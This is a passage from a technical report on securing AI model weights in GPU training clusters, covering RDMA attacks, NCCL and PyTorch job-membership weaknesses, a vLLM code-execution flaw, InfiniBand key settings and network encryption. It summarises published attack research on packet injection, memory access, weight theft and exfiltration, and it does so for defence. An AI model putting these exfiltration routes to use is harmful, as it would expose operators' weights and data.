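Under kernel bypass, the kernel can't refuse one transfer and allow the next, but it still creates the queue pairs and registers the memory. It can also end a connection by killing the process that owns it, after which it reclaims the queue pairs. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), which presents an RDMA design for programmable network cards, therefore overstates the case when it argues that bypassing the operating system means bypassing all of its security features and access controls.

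Losing the ability to inspect weights in the kernel probably matters less than it sounds. Few operators would scan terabytes of weights there even if they could, and a scanner would be another program with access to the plaintext. Losing the ability to control and record who reads what is much more serious.

The kernel stays in the trusted computing base on both paths because it controls the drivers, the IOMMU and the process that directs the transfers, so an inventory that omits it because RDMA "bypasses" it is wrong. Confidential computing can remove the kernel from the trusted computing base, but ordinary GPUDirect RDMA does not.

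When one job has whole servers to itself, the benefit of keeping weights out of host memory probably outweighs the loss of kernel control. That loss matters more when tenants share a server and its adapter, because the adapter's checks are then the main barrier between them.

### Missing audit records

A one-sided read, in which a remote machine fetches memory directly, leaves no entry in the software logs of the machine it reads from. Xing and colleagues point out that an attacker who has compromised a machine can use this to take data out of it quietly. The 15.6 GB shard from the 128-GPU example would take about a third of a second to copy over a 400-gigabit link. Zhu, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) give the same warning about an attacker with a stolen remote key in *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload*.

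Adapters count traffic, but the totals are of little use to an investigator. Baydamirli and Unat (2026) note in *SigmaTrace* that the GPU makers' profilers report these totals without attributing them to a process or a GPU. Attribution is poorest for transfers that the GPU starts itself, which the host can't see.

*SigmaTrace* fills much of that gap for performance engineers. It records calls to the RDMA libraries, which NCCL and the other communication libraries use. For transfers started by the GPU, it redirects the GPU's notification to a page of host memory, records the details of the request, and forwards the notification to the adapter. Tracing on the host slowed an NCCL all-reduce on 128 GPUs by 1.3%, and RCCL on 1,024 GPUs by less than 2%.

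The tracing tool has two security weaknesses. It runs inside the job's own process, so an attacker who controls that process can avoid it. It also records operations where they start, so if a hostile machine reads the weights, a trace on the victim's machine shows the connection being set up but not the read. A trustworthy record has to come from outside both programs, such as from a network switch.

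### From RFC 5042 to ReDMArk

This concern predates large AI models. Pinkerton and Deleganes (2007) analysed it in *Direct Data Placement Protocol (DDP) / Remote Direct Memory Access Protocol (RDMAP) Security* (RFC 5042), for a version of RDMA that runs over TCP and similar protocols. In their model, a privileged resource manager must ensure that no program can create a key for memory it has no authority to expose, and the adapter must then enforce the limits on each transfer.

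RFC 5042's most useful idea for an AI cluster is "partial mutual trust", meaning a set of connections whose endpoints assume that none of them will attack another. This describes the GPUs of one training job, but not two customers' jobs. RFC 5042 also lists ways a remote machine might misuse a valid key, such as reading stale data or using a buffer after the transfer is over. NCCL's buffer slots can keep the last pieces of a transfer until the next one, so stale data is a concern if the slots' access flags allow remote reads.

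Without testing any hardware, Pinkerton and Deleganes concluded that an implementation with all their recommended protections should be no less secure than the network protocols underneath. Fourteen years later, in *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) examined adapters for InfiniBand and RoCE and judged the protections insufficient against attackers both in the network and on its machines.

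Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six implemented attacks, four adversary models and eight mitigations. The list that Taranov and Rothenberger published with their code shows that the vulnerabilities are of three kinds:

- Six concern numbers or addresses that an attacker can predict, including remote keys, queue pair numbers and the locations of memory regions.
- Two concern access that is too broad. Programs put all their queue pairs into one protection domain, or use implicit on-demand paging, which can cover a program's whole address space with one key.
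- Two concern missing features: RDMA has no encryption or authentication of its own, and it offers few ways to detect an attack.

In Xing and colleagues' summary, the adversaries are an ordinary user on another machine, an administrator on another machine who can forge packets, someone who controls the network, and malware on a participating machine. Three of the six attacks only slow down or interrupt other people's work. Of the other three, one injects packets into someone else's connection, one accesses memory without permission, and one uses RDMA to help malware take data out unnoticed.

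The packet sequence number is one of the weak barriers. It has 24 bits, or about 16.8 million possible values, and the researchers could try all of them in 10 seconds on Mellanox adapters and 23 seconds on Broadcom ones. A 32-bit number would have 256 times as many values, but trying them all at the Mellanox rate would still take only about 43 minutes. Sequence numbers exist to keep packets in order, and making them longer would not make them a good way to authenticate packets.

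Part of the problem is that software doesn't use existing protections. Memory windows, for example, can restrict access to a single queue pair, but Xing and colleagues found that none of the 13 publicly available RDMA systems they examined used them. In *Patronus*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2023) attribute this to a common belief that fine-grained permissions are impractical with RDMA. They built a remote-memory system to show that protection and high performance are compatible.

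### Injection by an unprivileged user

*ReDMArk*'s injection tool needed administrator rights, which ordinary users don't have on a well-run cluster. In *NeVerMore*, Taranov and colleagues removed that requirement for an attacker on the victim's machine. They showed that any user could inject packets into any RDMA connection on the shared adapter, including the kernel's own.

The adapters let a second program set up a queue pair with the same destination as another program's, and RDMA packets contain no identifier for the queue pair that sent them. The receiving adapter therefore can't distinguish the attacker's packets from the victim's. With ordinary sockets, the operating system prevents this by reserving raw network access for administrators.

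The researchers could still inject packets after setting up IPsec, a standard form of network encryption, between two ConnectX-6 Dx adapters. Both users' traffic went between the same two addresses, so it used the same encryption keys. Encryption between machines protects against outsiders, but each machine still has to keep its own users separate.

The study's main target was NVMe over Fabrics, a protocol for using disks on other machines. An unprivileged user accessed individual blocks on remote disks, bypassing file system permissions. The attacks worked against both the Linux kernel's implementation and SPDK, a widely used alternative. This matters for weights because checkpoints may be stored on such disks. Other attacks broke or slowed connections, in one case cutting throughput from 2,713 MB/s to 0.04 MB/s.

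Taranov and colleagues did not test GPU memory, but the weakness probably affects it too, because the adapter applies the same kinds of checks to any registered region. If so, injected writes would threaten a shard's integrity more directly than its secrecy. The attack assumes that two users share an adapter without virtualisation. On a server with only one tenant, the attacker would have to be an intruder who had taken over a less privileged program.

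### A defence in the network switch

*Bedrock*, by Xing and colleagues, puts the missing checks into a programmable network switch, which every request passes through on its way to the memory. The switch stores which port each machine is connected to and drops packets that arrive from the wrong one. To separate programs on the same machine, small monitoring programs in the host's kernel record which process owns each queue pair. The switch also applies its own rules about who may read or write which addresses, and sends a record of each request to a logging server.

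The test cluster used ConnectX-4 adapters at 25 Gb/s and a switch with 32 ports at 100 Gb/s. *Bedrock* blocked the injection and unauthorised-access attacks in the tests, and its logs provided records for investigating data theft. With *Bedrock*, setting up a queue pair took 7.11 milliseconds instead of 7.04. In a standard database benchmark, requests took 3.2% longer on average and throughput fell by 1.0%.

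These are good results for the two things RDMA lacks most, proof of the sender and a log. But *Bedrock* assumes that the switches and the server infrastructure are trustworthy, and it relies on the host kernel to identify processes. It also has to read the RDMA headers, so it wouldn't work if encryption hid them from the switch. Taranov and colleagues add that suitable hardware isn't always available. None of the tests involved GPU memory or an AI job, and a link that carries weights today may be sixteen times as fast as the adapters tested.

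### Shared adapters and side channels

A side channel reveals information through timing or other effects of a shared component. *Pythia* found one in the adapter, which keeps recently used address information in a small cache. An attacker on another machine can tell whether a victim has used a particular part of memory by timing its own requests. One measurement took as little as 57 microseconds and was right 97% of the time. The method also revealed which entries a victim accessed in Apache Crail, a real storage system.

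The channel reveals which memory someone uses but not its contents, so no weights would leak directly. Ordinary training repeats the same transfers at every step, so its access pattern reveals little. A service that fetches selected parameters for each user request, like ByteDance's recommendation systems, is more exposed because its access pattern may reflect what its users are doing.

The same shared caches let one tenant slow down another. Wang and colleagues had one tenant open 100 queue pairs on a ConnectX-6 adapter, and a neighbour's throughput fell from 91.5 to 3.3 Gb/s although the link had spare capacity. *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) reports severe slowdowns between containers that share a BlueField-3. Wang and colleagues' remedy, a library that refuses requests above a quota, cut the throughput loss in a similar test from 94.5% to 0.08%, but they describe it as a way to contain resource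 use, not as a security boundary.

*Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap* (2025) describes NVIDIA's two options for giving Kubernetes containers access to the adapter. Containers can share one RDMA device, or each can have a virtual adapter through SR-IOV, a feature that makes one physical card appear as several. SR-IOV keeps tenants' memory apart better because the IOMMU can treat each virtual adapter separately. However, according to Wang and colleagues, SR-IOV does not divide the caches on the chip, so the timing and slowdown problems remain.

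### An attack that reached weights in GPU memory

*GPUBreach* did test GPU memory, though it attacked the GPU's page tables, not RDMA. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer, an effect in which rapid access to some memory cells changes bits in neighbouring ones. An ordinary GPU program altered its own page table this way and could then read and write all of the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys and a language model's weights from other processes on the same GPU.

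They then used the GPU to take over the host with the IOMMU switched on. The IOMMU lets the GPU write to certain buffers that its driver uses, and the driver didn't check their contents carefully enough. By changing those contents, the researchers corrupted kernel memory and gained full administrator rights. An IOMMU controls which addresses a device can write to, but it cannot check whether the data is safe. An attacker who controls a network adapter might be able to exploit a similar weakness in the adapter's driver, but the study did not examine this.

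The experiment used an RTX A6000, a workstation card, with error correction (ECC) turned off. Two cloud providers offered such cards with ECC off by default. The large GPUs that train leading models use a different type of memory, HBM, on which Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated Rowhammer attack. NVIDIA's notice suggests that several GPU generations may be affected. The result is a direct threat to the weights of a smaller model running on shared workstation cards, but for a frontier training cluster it is mainly a reason not to treat page tables as an absolute barrier.

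### What suppliers have fixed

Faults in a particular product are usually easier to fix than faults in the RDMA protocol. Positive Technologies, a security company, reported a flaw in Broadcom's NetXtreme-E adapter firmware, CVE-2025-56547, with a severity of 8.2 out of 10. Broadcom released an update. The weaknesses from the research studies have proved more persistent:

| Finding | Hardware tested | Tested on GPU memory? | What happened next |
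|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable identifiers (*ReDMArk*) | Mellanox and Broadcom adapters | No | A year later, Taranov and colleagues found predictable queue pair numbers on all 31 adapters they tested |
| Injection by a local user (*NeVerMore*) | Mellanox and Broadcom adapters | No, on remote storage | A thorough fix requires a change to the packet format |
| Exhaustion of queue pairs (*NeVerMore*) | Mellanox and Broadcom adapters | No | Suppliers pointed to existing limits in Linux that few administrators know about |
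| Timing side channel (*Pythia*) | ConnectX-4 | No | Xing and colleagues reproduced it with about the same accuracy |
| Changed page tables (*GPUBreach*) | RTX A6000 with ECC off | Yes | NVIDIA said that it may update its security notice |

The 31 adapters included ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx models, which are older than those in a new AI cluster. An operator should ask the supplier whether the firmware on current models generates keys and queue pair numbers randomly. Even if it does, the protocol still can't verify who sent a packet.

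### Configuration checklist

Zhu and colleagues recommend separate protection domains for each tenant, short-lived and narrowly scoped keys, and strict control of memory registration. They propose enforcing these rules on a DPU, close to the adapter, but did not test them with weights in GPU memory. The checklist combines their advice with the settings discussed above.

| Item | What to aim for | Remaining weakness |
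|---|---|---|
| Tenants per adapter | One, or a separate SR-IOV virtual adapter for each | Virtual adapters still share caches |
| ACS on physical servers | Off only where one tenant has the whole server and every device under the PCIe switch is trusted | The IOMMU doesn't check traffic between those devices |
| ACS on virtualised hosts | On, with a script that restores the settings after every reboot | A failed script can go unnoticed, so read the settings back |
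| ATS | On only where virtual machines need GPUDirect RDMA at full speed | The IOMMU's protection then depends on adapter firmware |
| IOMMU groups | All devices in a group assigned to the same virtual machine | Groups can change when ACS settings do |
| Registered memory | Only what a transfer needs, unregistered afterwards, with no implicit on-demand paging | Registering whole shards for speed makes each key more valuable |
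| Access flags | No remote reads where remote writes are enough; for NCCL, check net_ib.cc | A remote machine can still corrupt what it can write |
| Protection domains | Separate domains for peers that don't trust each other | No protection against packets injected into a legitimate connection |
| RDMA limits in Linux control groups | A cap on queue pairs and memory regions for each tenant | The limit is one total and doesn't distinguish types of object |
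| ECC on GPUs with GDDR memory | On | Up to 10% slower, with 6% less memory, and Rowhammer has beaten error correction on ordinary memory |
| Adapter firmware | Current, and for NetXtreme-E newer than 231.1.162.1 | Outsiders can't inspect most of the code |
| Audit records | Logs of connections and memory requests, kept outside the job's own process | Few switches can log individual RDMA requests |

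## Restricting who can join the job and the network

An intruder may be able to obtain shards without defeating the adapter's memory checks, by getting a training job to accept a process as a member. Such a process receives shards as part of its normal work, and the transfers look like any others. The intruder also needs the network to carry traffic between its machine and the rest, and operators can restrict both membership in the job and access to the network.

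### How a process joins a job

NCCL recognises members by a shared identifier. NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator* describes how a program uses it:

1. One process calls ncclGetUniqueId, which creates the identifier.
2. The program sends the identifier to every other process over any channel it likes, such as ordinary sockets.
3. Each process calls ncclCommInitRank with the identifier, the number of GPUs n, and its own rank, a unique number from 0 to n − 1.

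The processes then find each other over TCP, a stage called the bootstrap, and exchange the details they need for the fast connections.

The closest thing to authentication in this process is a number that AMD calls a "magic" value. Each communicator has its own magic value for the bootstrap. NCCL's other TCP handshakes use a built-in value unless the operator sets NCCL_SOCKET_MAGIC, and AMD suggests setting it to the job number from Slurm, a common cluster scheduler. Using the job number stops two jobs from connecting by accident, but it does little against an attacker, since other users of a cluster can often look up job numbers.

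Operators should therefore treat the identifier as a password and keep it out of logs and shared files. An intruder who has the identifier must still take a real member's place, because n is fixed and every rank is unique. This is most plausible at start-up or when the job is waiting for a replacement machine. NCCL can also split a communicator into smaller ones drawn from the same members, so an intruder admitted once can end up in later groups. A program can drop a suspect member by calling ncclCommShrink, which builds a new communicator without it, but the suspect keeps any weights it has already received.

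In a PyTorch job, the identifier usually travels through the TCPStore, a small key-value database that one process hosts and the others connect to. Gloo processes join through a procedure called rendezvous, which also relies on a shared store. Each process writes its address there, reads the other addresses, and connects to them directly. PyTorch provides the same kind of store for both Gloo and NCCL, so switching libraries doesn't improve access control.

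The store has no access control of its own. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the framework's distributed features have no authorisation protocol and send messages unencrypted. They also accept connections from anywhere and run the work they receive without checking it. Anyone who can reach these services over the network can run code with the privileges of the user who started the job. An attacker doesn't need to join the job, because their code can read the shard from a process that already has it.

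PyTorch made this choice for performance and does not treat it as a vulnerability. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* lists a report of code execution through PyTorch's distributed features as unfixed and unimportant, because PyTorch documents those features as being for internal use only. A clean vulnerability scan is therefore weak evidence that outsiders cannot reach the store.

The largest jobs may come to depend more on the TCPStore. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that at 100,000 GPUs, the last process waited 100 seconds to connect to NCCL's bootstrap server. NCCLX replaces that server with discovery through the TCPStore, which is faster but makes the list of members depend on a service that anyone on the network can write to.

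### The PyNcclPipe vulnerability

vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had a flaw in 2025 that shows how easily such a service becomes exposed. PyNcclPipe was an optional vLLM component that moved the KV cache between machines. It used NCCL for the data and a TCPStore for control messages. Operators could set an address with the option --kv-ip, and vLLM's developers intended this to keep the service on a private network.

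The TCPStore listened on every network interface anyway. PyTorch does this by default, and vLLM used the address only for outgoing connections, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-47277 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database. The control messages also used Python's pickle format, which can run code when loaded. An attacker on any network connected to the server could therefore run commands on it. PyNcclPipe didn't carry weights, but the server it exposed had them in GPU memory.

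Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) lists four conditions, all of which had to hold:

- The server ran vLLM's older V0 engine.
- It used PyNcclPipe in a version from 0.6.5 to 0.8.4.
- It had a connection to some network besides the isolated one.
- The operator relied on --kv-ip to keep untrusted networks out.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47277* gives the flaw a severity of 9.8 out of 10, while Red Hat rates it only moderate because its products isolate vLLM by default. Both ratings are reasonable, since the first applies to a server that attackers can reach and the second to Red Hat's usual customers. An operator who doesn't know which networks a server is on should use the higher rating.

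Version 0.8.5 forces the store to listen only on the private address. This limits who can connect but doesn't check who they are, so a compromised machine on the private network is still a threat. Other vLLM services have had similar problems. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026) describes a messaging socket that the main server of a multi-machine deployment opened on all interfaces, even when the deployment didn't need it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* records that the developers decided not to fix a remote code execution flaw in the V0 engine and told users to secure the network instead.

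### What to bind, firewall and authenticate

vLLM's *Security* states that all communication between machines is insecure by default and needs an isolated network. The advice applies equally to training jobs built on PyTorch. Even a vLLM server that runs on a single machine can open a TCPStore on all interfaces. The main services need the following settings:

| Service | Default | Where it should listen | Who should reach it |
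|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's TCPStore | All interfaces | One private address, where the program allows it | Machines in the same job |
| NCCL's connection sockets | An interface NCCL chooses, on any free port | The exact interface, set with NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME | Machines in the same job |
| NCCL's status service (RAS) | Port 28028 on the local machine, plus links between processes | The local machine only, or off | The job's administrators |
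| vLLM's KV cache transfer | 127.0.0.1, port 14579 | One private address | Machines in the same deployment |
| vLLM's web interface | An optional key that protects only some functions | Behind a proxy that permits only listed functions | The proxy |

A small mistake in an interface name can make the NCCL setting ineffective, because NCCL matches names by prefix. For example, "eth" selects every interface whose name starts with those letters. An equals sign before the name makes the match exact.

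NVIDIA's *Networking Troubleshooting* explains how to limit NCCL to a range of ports, such as 50000–51000, so that a firewall rule can cover the same ports. Its sample rule for Google Cloud names no permitted source, so Google Cloud allows connections from any address. An operator who copies the rule should list only the job's own addresses as permitted sources. AMD's *Troubleshooting for common GPU cluster networking issues* goes further and suggests turning off the firewall if a particular RDMA test fails. That may be fine for a short test on machines that hold no weights, but someone has to turn the firewall back on before the weights arrive.

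vLLM's API key needs similar care. It covers only addresses that begin with /v1, and anyone who can reach the server can use some other functions without it, including one that pauses the service and one that starts scaling operations. A development mode adds a function that runs arbitrary internal commands, which vLLM warns against enabling in production.

The libraries don't authenticate members, so in most clusters the scheduler has to. It decides where processes start and can require a machine to prove its identity before it gets a rank. The scheduler and the system that stores its credentials then belong in the trusted computing base. On Red Hat's container platform, OpenShift, an operator can limit connections with NetworkPolicy rules, and the software that enforces those rules also has to be trusted.

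Host firewalls protect only the setup stage, because RDMA transfers bypass the kernel. That traffic has to be controlled in the network or on the adapter.

### Partition keys on InfiniBand

According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, fifteen bits of an InfiniBand partition key give the partition's number, and the sixteenth gives the type of membership, full or limited. Two ports can communicate if their partition numbers match and at least one of them is a full member, so two limited members can't exchange data.

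Limited membership suits a shared service. A storage server can be a full member and its clients limited members, so each client can reach the server but not the other clients. GPUs in a training job have to reach each other, so they need full membership in their job's or tenant's partition.

The subnet manager writes the list of permitted partition keys into each port, and a program can only choose from that list. Every port also belongs to a default partition, which the network's managers use. If servers are full members of it, they can all reach each other, however the operator has set up the other partitions. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* therefore recommend limited membership in the default partition for everything except the management servers.

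By default, NCCL uses the first partition key in the port's list. On a misconfigured network, that key could give the job full membership in the default partition, and the job would run normally but without the isolation its owner expected. Since version 2.31, NCCL_IB_PKEY_VALUE selects a partition by its number, and the connection fails if the port doesn't have that key. This is safer than selecting by position, because the subnet manager may put the same key in different positions on different machines.

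### Management keys and device identifiers

A second token, the management key, protects the packets that configure the network, which partition keys don't cover. The subnet manager gives each port a key, and the port then rejects configuration changes that don't include it. At protection level 0, a port returns its key to anyone who requests it. At level 1, it hides the key but still answers other queries without requiring it, and from level 2 it checks every request. NVIDIA recommends level 2, a different key for each port, and new keys every 24 hours.

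Ports also need a way to recover if the subnet manager fails. When a port receives a wrong key, it reports this and waits, for 60 seconds in NVIDIA's recommended settings. If no subnet manager answers within that time, the port drops its protection so that a new subnet manager can take over. An attacker who could stop every subnet manager from answering might exploit this, so the network's security depends partly on keeping one available.

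The subnet manager with the highest priority takes control, so a separate key and a list of permitted managers prevent an unknown machine from claiming the role. NVIDIA also recommends the SMP blocker, the firmware setting that keeps a server from sending management packets, for every machine that doesn't run a subnet manager. Secure Host, which locks that setting, matters where tenants have administrator rights.

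The permitted lists identify devices by their GUID, a 64-bit identifier in the adapter's flash memory. NVIDIA says in one place that hardware maintains this number, which helps prevent impersonation, but warns in another that an untrusted adapter could report a false one, so it is safer to plan for false GUIDs. The subnet manager isolates devices that report the same GUID, but this can cut off the real device as well as the impostor, and it can't catch an impostor while the real device is switched off.

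A static topology file closes much of this gap. It lists which device should be connected to each switch port, and the subnet manager leaves unlisted devices unconfigured. An impostor would then have to use the right cable as well as the right number. Someone has to update the file whenever the cabling changes, which is probably why NVIDIA presents it as an additional defence rather than a basic setting.

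### NVIDIA's security profiles

These settings are easy to get wrong, and NVIDIA concedes that many operators don't use them. In June 2026, NVIDIA introduced three profiles that apply them together through Unified Fabric Manager (UFM). NVIDIA says applying them this way takes minutes instead of hours or days.

| Profile | Intended network | What it sets up |
|---|---|---|
| General | One tenant | Basic settings |
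| Bare Metal Cloud | Several tenants | Separation by partition keys |
| Secured Bare Metal Cloud | Several tenants, with stricter security | The above, plus random keys for all kinds of management traffic, access control by GUID, keys for network services, and rate limits |

An AI company with its own cluster may be wrong to choose the General profile, even though it is the natural choice. An intruder who takes over one server is in much the same position as a hostile tenant. NVIDIA's description of the strictest profile doesn't mention the static topology file or the SMP blocker, so operators should check those separately. The keys used to separate tenants are only access tokens, although the announcement describes tenants as "cryptographically and logically separated".

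UFM can also produce a validation report. According to NVIDIA's *Security Tab*, UFM checks two configuration files and the partition settings against the requirements for a secured bare-metal cloud, then lists errors, warnings and information. Testing the partition keys is optional, so operators should select it. The report is a good way to find a forgotten setting, but it is based on files and logs on the management system, which whoever controls that system could alter. It makes sense to add a practical test, such as trying to open an RDMA connection from a server outside the partition.

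The management system, UFM, also needs protection. NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook* explains how to connect it to NICo, NVIDIA's software for managing data-centre machines. UFM's default administrator password is 123456, and a replacement can be as short as four characters. In the runbook's example, an administrator's access token is valid for ten years, so anyone who copies it may be able to change partitions long after the theft. The runbook also describes a better choice, mutual TLS, in which both sides prove their identity with certificates.

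The runbook generates a 64-bit key by joining four values from the command shell's $RANDOM variable. Each value has only 15 random bits, so the key has at most 60, and the generator isn't suitable for secrets. An operator should use a cryptographic random number generator instead.

### RoCE, virtual adapters and DPUs

RoCE has no subnet manager, so operators separate tenants with standard Ethernet tools, mainly VLANs and overlays, neither of which encrypts the weights. A VLAN is a virtual network identified by a number in each packet's Ethernet header. The switch port should assign that number, because otherwise a tenant with administrator rights could choose another tenant's. An overlay, such as VXLAN, wraps each tenant's packets inside packets of the operator's own network. The device or software that adds and removes the wrapping controls which endpoints can communicate.

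With SR-IOV, the host's administrator can assign each virtual adapter, or virtual function, to one VLAN. The hardware then adds that VLAN's number to the tenant's packets, and the tenant can't choose a different one. This restriction relies on the host's kernel and the adapter's firmware, so it doesn't protect against an intruder with administrator rights on the host.

A data processing unit (DPU) handles the server's network traffic and enforces the rules itself, instead of relying on the host to do so. If the operator has locked the DPU's management functions, even a tenant with full control of the server can't change the rules. A DPU can also encrypt the traffic.

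NVIDIA is extending this approach with Scale-In, an architecture it announced in August for isolating tenants and containing AI agents (Albertson, 2026, *AI networking adds security*). Scale-In uses BlueField-4 DPUs, which collect data about memory and storage activity independently of the host. The article is based on an interview with an NVIDIA executive and gives no test results, so it's better evidence of NVIDIA's plans than of how well the isolation works.

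This adds another computer to the trusted computing base, with its own management network to protect. It is worth doing where tenants control their servers. A company that runs only its own jobs benefits less, but an intruder on one of its servers still can't rewrite the network rules.

### Sharing one adapter

Virtual functions separate tenants' addresses and memory, but the tenants still compete for the same chip. *Noisy Neighbor* gave two containers separate virtual functions on a BlueField-3. When one container opened many queue pairs and flooded them with small requests, the other's throughput fell from 26.61 to 1.64 Gb/s, a loss of 93.9%. The attacking container used less than 5 Gb/s, so a bandwidth limit might not have caught it. In a test with three victims, each lost more than 90% of its throughput within 40 seconds.

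The attacking container followed the RDMA protocol throughout, but it needed a second container on the victim's machine to connect to. An attacker might get one by starting containers until one lands there. The researchers proposed a defence that would slow abusive containers but left building it to future work.

With MTRDMA, the quota library that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026, a victim under attack lost 0.08% of its performance instead of 94.5%. When the attacker exhausted the adapter's cache for memory regions rather than queue pairs, the loss fell from 76.3% to 0.1%. The quota check adds about 36 microseconds to creating a queue pair and has no measurable effect on bandwidth.

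The check runs inside the tenant's own process, so a hostile tenant can skip it or rewrite the quota records. MTRDMA therefore also uses a limit in the Linux kernel, which the tenant can't change, and compares the two counts to detect tampering. The kernel and MTRDMA's management program have to be trusted. MTRDMA can't protect virtual machines that control their adapter directly.

The quotas may be too small for large jobs. Performance on a ConnectX-6 starts to degrade somewhere between 50 and 100 queue pairs per port, and the total across all tenants has to stay below that. If 128 GPUs in 16 servers all exchange data with each other, each GPU has 120 partners in other servers and needs 240 queue pairs at two per partner. MTRDMA is a better fit for small services that share an adapter than for frontier training, where each job normally has its adapters to itself.

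Both studies concern attacks on availability. The attackers slowed their victims down but didn't read any memory, and a quota wouldn't stop someone who had found a way to read it.

### What each measure stops

None of these measures encrypts the weights, so someone who controls a switch on the route can still copy them. Someone who controls the subnet manager can add a hostile machine to the right partition, but that machine must still join the job or get past the adapter's memory checks to reach the weights.

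| Measure | Added to the trusted computing base | Adversary it stops | Adversary it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private addresses and firewalls for job services | Host kernel and firewall management | Outsiders who try to reach the job's services | A compromised machine inside the firewall |
| Authentication by the scheduler | Scheduler and its credentials | A machine posing as a replacement | An intruder on a legitimate member |
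| Partition keys, with limited default membership | Subnet manager, UFM, switches and adapter firmware | Another tenant, even with administrator rights on its server | Anyone who controls the subnet manager or a switch |
| Management keys and the SMP blocker | The same components, plus stored keys | A server posing as the subnet manager | A thief with a UFM administrator's token |
| Static topology file | Whoever maintains the file | An adapter with a false GUID on the wrong port | A device with a copied GUID on the right port |
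| VLANs or overlays | Switch software and the system that configures it | Tenants on other virtual networks | Anyone who controls a switch |
| Virtual functions | Host kernel and adapter firmware | A tenant on the same server who tries to join another's network | An intruder with administrator rights on the host |
| Enforcement in a DPU | DPU firmware, operating system and management network | A tenant or intruder who controls the host | Anyone who controls the DPU or a switch |
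| Queue pair quotas | Host kernel and quota manager | A container that slows down its neighbours | Anyone who tries to read the weights |

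## Encrypting traffic between machines

Encryption can protect weights from someone who taps a cable or controls a network switch, which access controls can't do. How much it protects depends on where it starts and stops. If the network adapter encrypts the data, the host, the PCIe switch and the adapter still handle plaintext, whereas all three carry only ciphertext if a program on the GPU encrypts it. The starting point also determines where the key has to be, and an attacker who steals the key may be able to read traffic they recorded months earlier.

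Most of the methods use a cipher called AES-GCM. It turns a secret key and a nonce, a number that must be different for every packet sent under the same key, into a stream of random-looking bits. The sender combines the stream with the data by XOR, which flips a data bit wherever the stream has a 1, and the receiver flips the same bits back. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), hardware can compute the stream before the data arrives, so encryption adds almost no delay. If two packets share both a key and a nonce, an eavesdropper can XOR them to cancel out the stream, and may also be able to forge packets.

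AES-GCM adds a code to each packet that lets the receiver detect any alteration. Replay protection is a separate function that makes the receiver reject genuine packets it has already accepted. Without it, an attacker could record an encrypted RDMA write and resend it later, putting old weights back into a GPU's memory.

| Method | Where the key is | What still handles plaintext | Integrity and replay | Works with |
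|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | The ports at both ends of each cable | Hosts, adapters and every switch | Both | RoCE |
| IPsec in the adapter | The adapter, after the host's operating system installs it | Hosts and adapters | Both | RoCE version 2, which runs over IP |
| PSP | The adapter, which derives keys from a master key | Hosts and adapters | Integrity, with replay left to the protocol above | RoCE version 2, if the adapter supports the combination |
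| Ultra Ethernet security | The adapter | Hosts and adapters | Both | Ultra Ethernet only |
| Data processing unit (DPU) | The DPU | Hosts and DPUs, plus switches if it uses MACsec | Both, with MACsec or IPsec | RoCE |
| Software on the CPU | Host memory | GPUs and hosts | Depends on the software | InfiniBand and RoCE |
| Software on the GPU | GPU memory | GPUs | Depends on the software | InfiniBand and RoCE |

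None of the four protocols runs on native InfiniBand. MACsec protects Ethernet frames, IPsec and PSP need IP, and Ultra Ethernet's security layer is part of its own transport protocol. The operator of an InfiniBand cluster has to encrypt the data before it reaches the adapter or find an adapter with special-purpose encryption.

### MACsec

MACsec encrypts Ethernet traffic between two connected ports. Each switch decrypts an incoming frame, chooses the next port, and re-encrypts the frame with the next link's key. IP Infusion, a supplier, says in *MACsec* that the protocol adds a tag, a packet number and an integrity code to a frame. The two ends negotiate their keys automatically.

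MACsec is easy to add to an existing cluster because it works below RoCE, so neither NCCL nor the training program has to change. It protects traffic from an attacker who taps the cables but not from one who has taken over a switch, which is a serious gap given the recent flaws in switch operating systems.

High speeds also use up packet numbers quickly. The original MACsec format has 32-bit packet numbers, which form part of the nonce. A 400 Gb/s link that sends 4 KB packets carries about 12 million per second, so it runs out of numbers in just under six minutes and the ports then need a new key. A later version of the standard has 64-bit numbers, and an operator should check that both ends use it.

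### IPsec and PSP in the adapter

IPsec encrypts the contents of IP packets from one machine to another. Switches need only the addresses to forward the packets, so they don't need a key. This removes the switches from the trusted computing base for confidentiality, which MACsec can't do. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends combining protocols. Running MACsec underneath IPsec would also hide the IP addresses from someone tapping the cables.

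The adapter has to do the encryption, because RDMA bypasses the kernel's IPsec code. The operating system still decides which traffic each key covers. Taranov notes that IPsec rules apply to a remote address, not to individual queue pairs, which is why the injection attacks in *NeVerMore* worked even over IPsec. An intruder with administrator rights may also be able to copy the keys as the operating system installs them.

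Google designed PSP for data centres with very large numbers of connections. The adapter keeps a master key and derives each incoming connection's key from it when a packet arrives, so it doesn't have to store them all. The IETF draft standard *EESP Stateless Encryption* (July 2026) would bring a similar approach to IPsec and lists high-performance computing clusters as one use.

This saves little memory in a training job. By Taranov's figures, IPsec needs 16 bytes for the key and 16 bytes for the counter per connection, so the 240 queue pairs of a GPU in the 128-GPU example would need less than 8 KB. The saving matters more to a cloud provider whose machines communicate with many others. But the master key becomes a more valuable target, because anyone who copies it can derive the keys that depend on it.

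### Ultra Ethernet

Ultra Ethernet is an open standard for AI and supercomputer networks, first released in June 2025. It includes a new RDMA protocol that will coexist with RoCE for some time. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC*, Ultra Ethernet's security layer borrows ideas from IPsec and PSP but is compatible with neither, so existing adapters can't simply switch to it.

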